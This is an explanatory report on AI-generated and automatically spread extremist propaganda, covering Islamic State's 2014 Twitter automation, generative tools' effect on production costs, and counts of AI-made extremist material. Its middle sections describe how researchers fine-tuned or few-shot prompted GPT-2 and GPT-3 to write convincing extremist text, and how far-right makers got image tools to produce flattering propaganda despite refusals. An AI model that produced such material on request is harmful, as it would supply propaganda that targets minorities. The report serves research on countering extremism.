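# AI-Generated and Automatically Distributed Extremist Material: Production, Spread, Detection and Evidence

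## What is mass-produced extremist material, and how was it spread before generative AI?

Extremist material is text, images, audio or video that promotes hatred of a group, or violence against it, as part of an ideology or a cult of violence. AI systems that generate text, images and speech on request now let one person produce it in bulk, and automated accounts and social media ranking systems can spread it to people who never looked for it. Mass production predates these AI systems. In 2014 and 2015, supporters of Islamic State (also called ISIS), the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria, posted large amounts of the group's propaganda on Twitter, partly through automation. The successes and limits of that campaign are the baseline for judging what AI has changed.

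### Four overlapping terms

Scholars tend to define extremism by how a worldview sorts people. *AI Extremism* (Baele and Brace, 2024) uses the researcher J.M. Berger's definition, a worldview built on essentialised and antagonistic identities for an in-group and an out-group. "Essentialised" means that membership fixes what a person is, so nobody in the out-group can be an exception. For example, a poster that portrays a religious minority as a born enemy whom the nation must expel is extremist under this definition, though it may be legal. The phrase "cult of violence" extends the term slightly beyond Berger's definition to include material that celebrates mass killers for the killing itself, with hardly any doctrine.

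Terrorist content is a narrower, legal category. A video that praises a bombing and urges viewers to carry out another belongs in it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) lists five kinds, namely material that:

- incites terrorist offences, directly or by glorifying terrorist acts, and so creates a danger that someone will commit one;
- solicits a person to commit such an offence or contribute to it;
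- solicits a person to take part in the activities of a terrorist group;
- gives instruction in explosives, firearms, other weapons or specific methods, for the purpose of such an offence;
- threatens to commit one.

The law applies only to material that a service makes available to the public, so it does not cover email or private messaging. Platforms must comply with a removal order within one hour.

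Hate speech partly overlaps with both. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are, including their religion, ethnicity or gender. Someone can post an ethnic slur under a stranger's holiday photograph without belonging to any movement, and a bomb-making manual for a terrorist cell may contain no hate speech.

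Borderline content supports an extremist cause through hints, humour or symbols without clearly breaking a law or a platform rule. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, gives an example in *Boundaries to Borderline Content* (2025) of a post that disparages "race-mixing" by referring to mixing colours in a washing machine. GIFCT's *Borderline Content* (2023), from an industry forum on terrorism online, separates two senses of the term, one of which is speech that a democracy protects but that is out of place in public forums. Platforms usually use the term for content that comes close to breaking their own rules. Rogers (2025), in *The need for greater transparency*, quotes YouTube's definition and points out that it offers little help in recognising such content. ICCT would replace the term with "implicit extremist content" that is harmful,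 which can be checked for a concealed meaning, a hateful or exclusionary narrative, and serious harm that human rights law does not protect. However, national laws define "harm" differently.

### Why people dispute the boundaries

Most of these definitions depend on purpose and context, which a file alone may not show. A recording of an execution is terrorist content when Islamic State's media office posts it, but journalism when a broadcaster shows part of it in a news report. The European Union's legal definition excludes material disseminated for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to counter terrorism, as well as polemical or controversial views in public debate. Whoever assesses the material must determine its true purpose from its wording, its context, its potential for harm and whether a listed terrorist organisation made it.

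Satire is harder to classify, because its makers can always say they were joking. ICCT describes a deepfake, a synthetic image or video of a real person, that two Dutch members of parliament from the Party for Freedom circulated. It showed Frans Timmermans, then leader of the Green and Labour alliance, taking money from a hardworking Dutch citizen and giving it to a Muslim family. Threatening replies followed. ICCT leaves open whether the post was satire or incitement.

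Religious language is hard to filter because both Islamic State's supporters and many Muslims who loathe the group post scripture. *The ISIS Twitter Census* (Berger and Morgan, 2015) lists the automated tools that supporters used most. Judging by their names, five of the top seven were services for posting prayers or verses of the Quran. A filter that treats such language as suspect will mostly flag posts by ordinary devout Muslims. Rogers reports that platforms have already removed harmless Arabic posts while reducing terrorist content, and that users may stop posting in Arabic as a result.

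Defining extremism is politically contentious. Platforms often rely on governments' lists of terrorist organisations, which, Rogers notes, tend to include foreign groups more than domestic ones, so extreme-right content often escaped the label. The 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, made this inconsistency plain. Britain tried to define the term more precisely in the UK government's *New definition of extremism* (2024), which covers the promotion of an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to make it easier for others to do either. Ministers denied that it would catch conservative opinions. A commentary in The Conversation, *Michael Gove’s extremism definition*, judged it likely to be as contentious as the wording it replaced.

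The dispute is sharper in the United States. Patel (2026) warned in *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists* that false claims of foreign ties could let the government use tools meant for groups like ISIS against its domestic opponents. In an article on Techdirt's *radical extremism* page, Melinda Haas traced a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters to a presidential directive that Congress never approved. The administration describes the campaign as a response to "radical left terrorism".

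Every count of extremist material depends on what the researchers chose to include. Berger and Morgan counted only accounts that overtly supported Islamic State, and thought this rule probably understated the support in their data.

### Production, distribution, exposure, effect

Any harm from propaganda comes at the last of four stages: production, distribution, exposure and effect. Production is making the material. Distribution is putting it where other people could come across it and copying it onwards. Exposure happens when a person sees or hears it. An effect is a change in what that person thinks, feels or does, which can range from a vague shift in sympathy to planning an attack.

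Measuring one link reveals little about the next. A count of forty thousand tweets in a day measures distribution, but most of those tweets may have gone unread. View counts come closer to measuring exposure, though software can inflate them. The output of videos can rise tenfold without people watching any more of them. Exposure can also grow without more production, as when one video made by hand reaches millions because a platform keeps showing it. Tweets, accounts and files are easy to count, so much of the available evidence concerns the early links, while the public worries about the last one.

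### Models, feeds and automated accounts

A generative model is an AI system that produces new text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from examples. Developers train a text model by having it repeatedly predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of writing. After each round of predictions, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right answer slightly more probable. The finished model writes by producing one fragment, adding it to the text so far, and predicting the next. Many image models instead learn to remove noise from pictures, and they make a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by a written description. Baele and Brace distinguish generative models from pattern-recognition models, which sort existing items into categories. Unlike a photocopier, a generative model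 can produce a different item for each of a thousand requests, varying the words, style or language.

A recommendation feed is a platform's automatic selection of posts for each user, based on predicted interest. The software gathers candidate posts, estimates how likely the user is to watch, like or share each one, and shows those with the highest scores. It then uses the user's response to make the next selection. Unlike a timeline of chosen accounts, the feed can show people posts from accounts they don't follow. For *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation on extremism, watched five AI-made TikTok videos glorifying jihadist attackers, and the feed began offering their accounts similar ones without further prompting. Twitter had a simpler version a decade earlier, a panel that suggested accounts to follow. In 2013 Berger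 found that following one or two jihadist supporters was enough for the panel to suggest more.

An automated account, or bot, is a social media account that software runs wholly or in part. The software posts on a schedule or in response to a trigger, without anyone typing. Many uses are harmless, such as businesses scheduling announcements. Partial automation is also common, and it makes bots harder to define because a person can chat normally from an account while an app posts other things through it. Coordinated accounts, by contrast, act together while appearing independent, and people can run them entirely by hand.

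### From media offices to Twitter

Jihadist groups long produced propaganda much as a publisher would. Al-Qaeda had an English-language magazine, *Inspire*. Islamic State produced *Dabiq* and later *Rumiyah*, as well as an official newsletter, and its Khurasan branch later borrowed from all three magazines for one of its own. ISD also cites an official Islamic State publication in which the group told its media workers that their work was a form of combat.

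On Twitter, a few official operatives posted links to files they had uploaded to video and file-sharing sites. A circle of committed users spread those links, and a wider group of supporters repeated them. Berger and Morgan had found only 79 official accounts by the end of December 2014, and the private ones among them averaged 150 followers.

Islamic State began automating its posts on Twitter in the spring of 2014. *How ISIS Games Twitter* (Berger, 2014) describes an Arabic-language app that the group promoted as a way to follow its news. Anyone who installed the app gave it permission to post through their account. Somebody in the group's social media operation then chose tweets, which the app posted from every user's account at staggered times while the users kept tweeting as usual. The app sent almost 40,000 tweets in a single day as the group's fighters entered the Iraqi city of Mosul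 that June. A few days later, its users posted thousands of copies of one threatening image about Baghdad, enough to put it among the first results of a Twitter search for the city's name. Berger's article reports hundreds of sign-ups and the later census reports thousands of accounts, so the number of users is uncertain. Twitter shut the app down in June.

Supporters also organised by hand, with hundreds or thousands of them repeating a hashtag at set hours until Twitter listed it as trending, which brought it to people outside the network. In one such campaign, analysed in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, some 20,000 tweets, about two-thirds of the total, came in the first seven hours. Berger had counted roughly 28 users for every 100 tweets with the campaign's Arabic hashtag, so the average participant posted three or four times.

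The tactic made support look larger than it was. In February 2014 Islamic State's hashtag often drew more than 10,000 mentions a day. Its rival Jabhat al-Nusra had a similar number of supporters online, but its hashtag drew between 2,500 and 5,000. The app was not yet in wide use, so it cannot explain the gap.

Berger and Morgan's census estimated the size of the whole network. They began with 454 known accounts, collected the nearly 47,000 accounts that these followed, and ranked them by how likely each was to belong to an overt supporter, checking samples by hand. They estimated that supporters used at least 46,000 accounts in the autumn of 2014. They set an upper limit of about 90,000 but doubted that the true figure was close to it. The estimate excludes bots but counts every account of a person who ran several, so there were fewer supporters than accounts.

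After excluding 3,301 accounts that mainly sent automated or spam content, the study analysed 5.4 million tweets from the 20,000 highest-ranked accounts, an estimated 93 per cent of which belonged to supporters. In all, it detected automation in some tweets from 6,216 accounts. Perhaps a fifth or more of the remaining tweets came from bots or apps, but this share includes tweets from devotional services and ordinary scheduling tools as well as propaganda bots. Thousands of the bots existed to promote Islamic State's releases, and many of these were created in small clusters after the app ended.

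From September 2014 Twitter suspended supporters' accounts in large numbers, which shrank the network without eliminating it. The group's own media offices weakened later, as it lost its territory in Iraq and Syria. Volunteer supporters in many countries had set up their own outlets, with names, logos and release schedules, and these kept material circulating when official channels stopped publishing. Ayad (2025), in *A decade after the 'Caliphate'*, put the number of these outlets at more than 93, some partly defunct, with alliances of as many as 20 groups. ISD's count in 2026 was above 107. Ayad argues that governments and platforms had concentrated on official channels while the unofficial ones spread.

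### What held propagandists back

In 2014, the app and the bots could only copy material that people had filmed, edited, designed or written, and few volunteers had those skills. Some of the outlets Ayad surveyed only recycled existing content, with poor design and translation. Most imitated the look of the official media or of one another.

Time was also limited, and a small number of people contributed most of it. Berger and Morgan found that 40 per cent of the supporters they studied sent less than one tweet a day over the lifetime of their accounts. They credit much of the group's success to between 500 and 2,000 hyperactive accounts that posted in concentrated bursts.

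Language was another limit on the spread of this material. Of the supporters whose settings the census recorded, 73 per cent had Twitter set to Arabic, 18 per cent to English and 6 per cent to French, and no other language passed 1 per cent. Settings are a rough guide, since many people tweeted in more than one language. Reaching Somali or Indonesian readers required a volunteer who could write in their language. By 2025 the unofficial outlets were working in Somali, Indonesian, Kurdish, Pashto, Amharic, Russian and Filipino.

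However much supporters posted, their audience remained limited. Their accounts had a median of 177 followers, against 61 for an ordinary active user, but no overt supporter in the census had more than 50,000, on a platform with 284 million monthly users. About 44 per cent of the followers were themselves accounts in the census. The selection method favoured inward-looking accounts, which raised that share, but Berger and Morgan still judged the network to be very internally focused. Its members depended largely on trending hashtags and search results to reach outsiders.

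## How do generative tools change what it takes to produce it?

In 2014, Islamic State's online supporters could copy far more material than they could create, because few had the skills or time to make their own. Generative models now do much of the skilled work. People still choose the subject, discard bad drafts and correct the rest.

### Which labour the tools replace

Writing an article used to require someone who knew the movement's vocabulary and could finish a piece on time. A language model can draft one in seconds, so people who write badly or would never have started can now publish too. In 2024 Baele and Brace judged that one person could produce a whole magazine in a day, including the articles, illustrations and logos. Some of the best field evidence for these gains comes from state propaganda. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without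 sacrificing credibility*, a Russian-backed website published more after it adopted AI, and the diversity of its topics nearly doubled. The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the invasion of Ukraine from before or after the change. There was no significant difference in how credible readers found the site or how much they agreed with the articles.

A written description is now enough to make a poster that once required a designer, or a scene that once required a camera and people willing to pose. Synthetic pictures existed before image models became good and freely available, but GIFCT (2023) notes that making them took some technical knowledge. Around the Dublin riots of November 2023, far-right accounts shared AI-made pictures of strong, archetypal Irishmen. Baele and Brace point out that the pictures were obviously fake, but they did not need to be realistic because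 their purpose was to raise morale. Speed can matter more than realism. In an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, James Stevenson describes a picture that appeared on X less than three hours after the murders of children in Southport, England, in July 2024. It showed men in Muslim dress with knives outside Parliament, beside a crying child.

Video used to take the most labour, because somebody had to film or find footage, cut it and add sound. A template tool comes with a ready-made scene, with the movement and timing already worked out. The user adds a picture of a person, and the software generates a clip with that person in the scene. During the 2026 World Cup, people used such templates to put themselves in the stands at football matches. ISD found supporters of jihadist violence putting well-known attackers there instead, while others turned official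 Islamic State footage into cartoons. These makers need no editing skill, but they can make only what the template allows, which may be one reason why the clips glorify killers and contain little doctrine.

Voice cloning lets producers make a recording without the speaker's involvement. The software learns a person's voice from recordings and reads out any text in it, even if the person is dead or in hiding. Stéphane Baele reported in CREST's 2022 guide *Artificial intelligence and extremism* that freely available models could do this convincingly from fewer than a thousand five-second clips, which is under an hour and a half of speech. Producers no longer need human newsreaders either. Stevenson describes an Islamic State media operation that generates bulletins in several languages, with lifelike synthetic presenters in the style of CNN or Al Jazeera.

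Music generators replace the composer, the singer and the recording studio. After the Southport murders, people used one to make xenophobic songs with synthetic vocals. Jihadist supporters have also generated nasheeds, the religious chants their movements use as anthems.

Transcription and translation may do the most to widen the audience for extremist material. Speech recognition turns a recorded sermon into text, and a language model translates it. Islamic State's supporters have used both on statements first made in Arabic, as Baele notes in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter. Generative tools can also make a familiar voice speak a foreign language. Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, sent residents recorded phone messages in his cloned voice, in languages he does not speak, such as Mandarin and Yiddish.

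Finally, a model can rewrite one item many times. It can reword a leaflet for students, for pensioners and for fifty different towns, or put a new background behind the same poster. The reworded leaflets may still make the same argument in the same way. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible* describes early findings from a Norwegian project, which suggest that AI-written propaganda uses a narrower range of persuasive techniques than human propaganda. It often appeals to unnamed authorities, with phrases such as "experts believe".

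### Why examples are enough

A language model can imitate a style without being given a description of it. It predicts each word fragment from all the text that comes before. The likely next word in a legal contract differs from the likely next word in a teenager's chat, so training favours parameters that respond to vocabulary, tone and layout. If a request contains a few samples of one style, the most probable continuation is more of that style, and the parameters don't change. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrow collection of texts, which changes the parameters and makes the style the model's default.

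Chatbots can imitate many kinds of speakers. 404 Media reported on researchers who trained a chatbot on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which an audience questions politicians, journalists and other public figures, and added some biographical information from Wikipedia. The chatbot answered audience questions in the style of those guests. A representative sample of 948 people in Britain judged its answers more authentic and coherent than the guests' real answers.

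Models also encounter extremist writing in their training data. *Beyond the pale* (2026) found about one extremist document in every 2,000 in a sample of training data, and describes that rate as a lower bound. At that rate, a billion documents would include half a million extremist ones.

Extremist communities, however, are harder to imitate than television guests, because many of them use slang and allusions that insiders understand and outsiders get wrong. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of how language models handle such vocabulary, calls it a cryptolect. Models also have some trouble imitating ordinary online chat. Futurism reported on a study in which an automated test identified posts by open-weight models (models that anyone can download and alter) on X, Reddit and Bluesky with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy. The test relied on statistical traces, though, and a person scrolling past may notice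 nothing.

### Tay and GPT-3

The first famous case of a model picking up extremist language was Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that talked with people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. As a prank, some users sent it racist and misogynist remarks. It began producing its own, and Microsoft closed the account in less than a day. IBM had a milder version of the problem in 2012, when its Watson system started using slurs after training on text that included Urban Dictionary, a slang website. The users who provoked Tay needed no technical skill, but they could not control what it produced, and insults are of little use to an organised movement.

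Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California made the first deliberate assessment in 2019, using OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on the full manifestos of white supremacist mass killers, which took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer. The output was convincing, but it always read like a manifesto, and the team could not easily turn a white supremacist model into an Islamist one.

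A year later OpenAI gave the institute access to its successor, GPT-3. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) reported that a few sample posts or paragraphs could now replace those hours of training. When they asked GPT-3 plain questions about QAnon, the American conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of child abusers, it gave mostly accurate and neutral answers, including that there was no evidence for the central figure's claimed intelligence background. After being shown three sample answers from a believer's point of view, it answered the same questions from that point of view. It could also imitate a neo-Nazi forum thread with several participants who wrote in different tones, and it wrote antisemitic text in Russian in response to instructions in English.

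McGuffie and Newhouse took their examples from the first or second attempt rather than picking the best of hundreds. However, they judged the output's credibility themselves, without testing it on independent readers, and their conclusion that it could radicalise people was a forecast. They thought OpenAI's preventive measures were strong and worried more about copies of the technology without them.

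### Could experts tell the difference?

In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele, Naserian and Katz (2025) put that question to experts on extremist language. Baele had published the main results in the CREST guide three years earlier. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on genuine extremist texts, limiting their time and resources to what an extremist group might have. They generated thousands of items in several styles, including white supremacist writing, and tested two of the styles in surveys. One survey used paragraphs in the style of Islamic State's magazines, and the other used forum posts in the style of incels, or "involuntary celibates", an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships.

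The respondents were academics who had published peer-reviewed analyses of Islamic State or incel language, depending on the survey. General knowledge of either group was not enough. Each survey mixed synthetic texts with genuine ones and set two tasks. In the first, the experts judged whether a text was Islamic State (or incel) content or something else, without knowing that a model had written some of the texts. In the second, the researchers told them that a model had written some of them.

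In the first task, the experts attributed fake Islamic State paragraphs to Islamic State in 87 per cent of evaluations, compared with 86 per cent for genuine paragraphs. In the second task, they did only slightly better than guessing and had little confidence in their answers. The synthetic incel posts also received high credibility scores.

It is easy to read too much into the 87 per cent figure, because an expert who does not suspect forgery is judging whether a paragraph sounds like Islamic State, and a model fine-tuned on the group's magazines should sound like it. The second task is better evidence because the experts were looking for fakes and still missed them.

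The findings are also limited because the passages were short and stood alone, whereas online readers see who posted a text and what that account posted before. The respondents were scholars of these communities rather than members, who might spot an inauthentic text sooner. Recognising a text as typical of a movement is also very different from being persuaded by it.

GPT-3's output usually needed human selection and editing. Much of it was junk that no informed reader would have believed. Most of the rest became credible only after someone fluent in the jargon made small corrections, for example to places that did not fit the story. A small minority was convincing without changes. Longer texts needed more repair because they tended to lose coherence.

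Today's models are far better than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and they have overcome its worst weakness, which was losing coherence in long documents. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on news articles written by people and by six language models. The participants could not reliably tell them apart, even when the model was small and open-weight. News is easier to imitate than incel slang, though, and the participants were not specialists. Still, a repeat of Baele's survey could hardly produce a higher score, since the fakes already did as well as the real texts. Better models would instead reduce the amount of text discarded and the hours spent on correction. An extremist might not be able to get such work out of a leading company's model, however, because developers now block many such requests.

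### A magazine in ten languages

Baele concluded from the junk output that models were too imperfect to turn out manifestos endlessly at the press of a button, as other writers had imagined. He argued that their real power lay in economies of scale, meaning that the average cost of an item falls as the number of items rises. He wrote that "the cost of creating such content is about to plummet."

Translation shows the size of the effect. If the publisher of a 5,000-word gardening magazine wants it in ten more languages, the job comes to 50,000 translated words. The prices below are assumed round numbers, and real ones vary by language and supplier.

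| | Human translators | Model alone | Model plus a human check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed rate | 12 cents a word | $3 per million fragments read, $15 per million written | The model's price plus 4 cents a word |
| Cost of ten languages | $6,000 | About $1.70 | About $2,000 |
| Cost of one more language | $600 | About 17 cents | About $200 |
| Working time | 20 days, at 2,500 words a day | Minutes | About 50 hours, at 1,000 words an hour |

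The model's cost is calculated for reading the English text ten times, at about 6,500 word fragments each time, and writing about 10,000 fragments per language. Even at ten times the price, the model would cost only $17, so nearly all the remaining expense is the person who checks the result.

A checked translation saves two-thirds of the money and an unchecked one saves nearly all of it, so the gain depends on how much mistakes matter. The gardening publisher would probably pay for the check, since a wrong dose of weedkiller could lead to a lawsuit. Someone flooding a platform with slogans may not care about mistakes, but an outlet that quotes scripture has to, because a mistranslated verse would embarrass it in front of the people it wants to impress.

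Few extremist outlets pay translators by the word. For those that rely on volunteers, a model is mainly useful for translating when no volunteer is available. However, models tend to be weaker in languages with less written material online, and volunteers are often scarce in those languages too.

For the same reason, Baele's argument holds even when much of a model's output is unusable. Suppose a propagandist needs 20 minutes to write a convincing post, or 200 minutes for ten. If a model drafts twenty posts, half of them useless, and the propagandist spends two minutes rejecting or fixing each one, ten usable posts take 40 minutes. The advantage disappears if checking a draft takes ten minutes, half as long as writing a post, and checking GPT-3's longer texts often took more than half as long as writing them. Better models have made Baele's caution about one-click output look dated, but they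 have strengthened his point that the tools reduce the work involved.

Generative tools make less difference where production was never the difficulty. Supporters who only repeat slogans can already copy them, so the tools help most where a group needs new material in many languages. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, accept that the tools make propaganda faster and cheaper to produce in larger volumes, but see little evidence so far that this changes the nature of terrorism. They also mention that a group using an AI service risks leaving evidence of its activity or giving the authorities advance warning.

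### What the tools do not supply

Making material easier to produce does not by itself bring more readers. An account that posts ten times as much still starts with the same followers. Online translations are also useless to people who are offline. Glazzard and his colleagues note that only 13 per cent of people in Chad, and fewer than 20 per cent in Mozambique, used the internet in 2025, though both countries face severe terrorist threats.

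Generating extremist text is easier than earning followers' trust, and Baele and Brace describe two ways that using AI can damage that trust. A preacher or ideologue may lose his standing if followers catch him passing off AI-generated work as his own, a risk they call a legitimacy hazard. A group that relies heavily on synthetic material may also come to look hollow, even if it never hid its use of AI, which they call authenticity depletion. The first danger is greatest for jihadists, whose authority rests on scripture and recognised scholars. Islamists have debated which uses of AI their religion permits, and some supporters distrust the material.

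Baele and Brace therefore expect groups such as Islamic State to have people write doctrine and poetry, which earn respect, and to use models for newsletters and the social media accounts of unofficial supporters. They add that a group in decline would take more risks, since it has less to lose and fewer people to do the work. This prediction seems sensible for organisations that care about their reputation with their followers.

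It fits the newest producers less well. ISD reports that some jihadist groups have called using AI an obligation while asking supporters to use it responsibly, and that younger supporters have ignored the guidance completely. A teenager who puts a bomber into a football video claims no religious learning, has no scholarly reputation to lose, and does not need an official media office, which once controlled the cameras, the editors and the logo. The groups can still say which material is theirs, but they have lost much of their control over what others make in their name.

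## How much AI-made extremist material has been found, and who makes it?

Researchers have archived more than 20,000 pieces of AI-made extremist material, but they do not know how much exists or what share of all extremist material it makes up. The makers they can identify are mostly unofficial: supporters of jihadist groups, far-right activists, fans of mass killers and people who just want views. Established groups adopted AI tools more slowly than governments had feared.

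### From 5,000 items to 20,000

The first large count appeared in November 2023, in *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI* by Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist content. Its analysts had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items shared in terrorist and violent extremist spaces online in support of violent Islamist and neo-Nazi ideologies. Tech Against Terrorism thought extremists were using the tools chiefly to speed up work that people were already doing. The archive includes only items that analysts came across and recognised as synthetic, so it cannot show how common such items are.

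Reports of the figure soon became inconsistent. Axios's *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) gave 5,000 as a weekly number, or about 260,000 items a year. Tech Against Terrorism compared the items with two different totals. Its briefing called them a small fraction of the terrorist material it sees in a year, which would make AI-made items rare. Elsewhere it called them a fraction of the AI-made terrorist material on the internet, which would mean its analysts had missed most of it. Both statements can be true, but they give very different impressions of the problem.

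The following year the archive passed 20,000 items, the organisation wrote in *OpenAI Report Highlights Need to Tackle Disinformation Actors*, a comment on OpenAI's first report about the abuse of its models. The organisation added that messaging apps very probably held far more.

This does not show that production rose fourfold, because an archive only ever grows, and it grows faster when more people are searching. If analysts check 100 channels and find 50 AI-made items in each, the archive holds 5,000. If they then find 50 in each of another 300 channels, it reaches 20,000, although no channel is producing more than before. To measure growth in production, they would have to check the same channels at regular intervals and identify AI-made items in the same way each time. Neither total comes from such a comparison.

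Very few studies can give the share of extremist posts that contain AI-generated content, because that requires counting the posts without it too. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) cites one that does, an analysis of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. About 2 per cent of the posts contained AI-generated content. That is low for a movement that had used AI pictures so visibly after the Southport murders, but the figure covers one country's far right on one platform and is more than a year old.

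Every count also depends on somebody recognising that the material was made with AI. In Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026), German monitors describe the images they studied only as presumed to be AI-made. AI use is harder to recognise in text. Broekaert and Clarke found in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that Islamic State's supporters had used chatbots for translation, often without acknowledging it. An archivist will probably file a leaflet translated this way as ordinary propaganda, because it looks like any other leaflet. As the tools improve and their output becomes harder to recognise, the counts could fall even while use rises.

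### The "Slop Jihad" videos

In its study of AI slop, meaning low-quality content made quickly and in bulk with AI, ISD looked at much less material but learned more about the makers. Its researchers spent six months watching jihadist slop on TikTok through accounts that searched and viewed but never liked or followed anything. They noted which producers TikTok recommended, took search terms from them, such as the names of attackers, and searched for more. They counted only videos that were made wholly or partly with AI and featured at least one jihadist ideologue or attacker. They found 150 such videos from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total.

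The sample averaged about two videos per account and 36,000 views per video, though the views were very uneven. One clip that put a terrorist in a football crowd drew 187,000 views. A cartoon that restaged an Islamic State drowning video, with pigs as the prisoners, drew fewer than 4,000. Between June and August 2026, one account posted 25 cartoon versions of official Islamic State propaganda, which together drew about 137,000 views. That is some 5,500 each, far below the sample average, though it reflects only one account.

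The most popular character was the preacher who led the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, which killed 269 people. The videos show him as a DJ, at the piano, painting a church, and facing the Christchurch attacker at the weigh-in for a cage fight. ISD sorted the people who make such videos into three types based on their posts, usernames, pictures and profile texts.

"Purists" support Islamic State, al-Qaeda or a similar group. They turn official propaganda into cartoons and try to place it where other extremists will share it. A second type comes from the True Crime Community, an online fandom of mass killers. Its members in this sample celebrate attacks on Christians, often as revenge for attacks on Muslims such as the one in Christchurch. They are drawn to individual killers more than to a cause, and some also admire a commander of the Lord's Resistance Army, a non-jihadist Ugandan rebel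 group. The remaining producers are trolls without a fixed ideology, who make content about terrorist violence to get attention and demean its victims. ISD found mock crisp advertisements showing a young man who had begged for his life before Islamic State executed him at Camp Speicher in Iraq.

All three types watch, share and comment on one another's videos. ISD attributes much of the production to the fandom and to supporters of jihadist groups, but does not say how many of the 71 accounts belonged to each type. The study therefore does not show how much of this material comes from people who want an Islamic state and how much from teenagers who enjoy shocking others. The videos hardly ever call for violence and mostly revel in past violence, so their content does little to distinguish the two groups. It is also hard to say whether a video of a dancing bomber creates the danger of further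 attacks that the European Union's definition of terrorist content requires.

ISD calls TikTok the most important platform for this material. The researchers found little of it on Instagram and Facebook, but they searched there with terms gathered on TikTok. Producers on other platforms may use other words, so TikTok's lead could be smaller than it looks. The search terms came from TikTok's recommendation feed, so the method also favours material the feed was already promoting.

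Of the 71 accounts, 42 were still active on 2 September 2026, so TikTok's ordinary moderation had removed at most 29 by then. All 71 were gone by 8 September, the day ISD published its findings.

The 150 videos in the sample drew a modest number of views in total. According to CREST, the AI picture of men with knives outside Parliament that spread after the Southport murders drew around 900,000 views, equal to a sixth of that total. Baele and Brace mention a much bigger number from 2023, more than 540 million TikTok views for the three main hashtags of a campaign promoting Muhammad Qasim, an Islamist preacher. His followers, who present him as the Mahdi, a promised redeemer, promoted him with deepfakes of well-known imams and politicians. The hashtag views include every video that carries the tags, whether or not it used AI, so the deepfakes themselves must have had fewer views.

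### Four kinds of maker

Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky summarise their longer report, *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence*, in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), published by VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism. They found that Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists (including incels) and nihilistic communities all use AI to generate and edit pictures and videos, but for quite different purposes.

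The Salafi-jihadist material was the most restrained. It largely avoided gore, and it avoided human faces because Salafi Islam forbids depicting them. Its makers preferred lions, horses, masked fighters and men at prayer, usually with a nasheed to make the meaning clear to followers. In contrast, the videos ISD studied focus on the attacker's face. Many of these come from fans and trolls outside the movement, but the purists ISD identified also turned a dead Islamic State spokesman into a cartoon, so some committed supporters evidently ignore the rule against depicting faces.

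The extreme right has no such rule, and Wells found its AI propaganda more widespread than the jihadists', with anti-immigration images and videos in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland. Much of it flatters the in-group. The German monitors describe an Instagram account with 24,000 followers whose pictures show proud, blond, white families, with strong men and mothers raising children. Migrants appear with cynical smiles or as a threat. A shop sells the pictures as stickers. The monitors believe the pictures were made by an activist in the Identitarian Movement, a far-right network, who also runs a media company. They note that people have linked the company to AI-generated content in the Alternative for Germany party's election campaign.

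Baele and Brace noticed in 2024 that flattering pictures were the most common kind. They explained that the leading image tools refused openly hateful requests but would still produce a picture of a handsome family. Other far-right makers have since produced many kinds of hateful material. VOX-Pol describes Christian imagery mixed with Nazi symbols, Holocaust denial in the form of jokes, and "cute" scenes of mass murderers, such as the Christchurch attacker on a child's pink bicycle. Makers often add how many people the killer murdered. Some of these videos drew many thousands of reactions on platforms like TikTok.

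In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland, shortly after emailing a manifesto to a newspaper. According to Wells, he had used generative AI to draft the manifesto and prepare for the attack. Baumgartner (2025), in *AI at the Centre*, considers his choice of victims clear evidence of a misogynist motive. Counts of AI-made images would miss this case, because the material was a single document that the boy relied on a newspaper to publicise.

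Nihilistic communities celebrate violence for its own sake, and VOX-Pol found crude AI memes widespread among them. Their taste for violence also appears in AI-made TikTok cartoons. In the examples that *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) describes, smiling vegetables torture and dismember one another. Some copy the look of drug cartels' killings. One opens like an official Islamic State video, and in another a carrot caliph promises his army that their state will return. An account that posts such cartoons refers in its profile to a neo-Nazi terrorist group and a nihilistic network. Pugnana concludes that the makers were imitating a style, and that committed supporters of these movements did not make the cartoons directly.

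It is unclear whether a carrot caliph video should count as extremist material, because some viewers will see it as mocking Islamic State and others as celebrating it. The comments, where users explain the references and say where the original material comes from, may be more extremist than the cartoon. Researchers who include such videos will report a large amount of extremist material, while those who require a recognisable ideology will report very little. Platforms have a similar problem. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in the second part of their article, argue that much AI-generated extremist content falls below the thresholds for moderation because many of the rules target obvious names and slogans, explicit propaganda or direct incitement.

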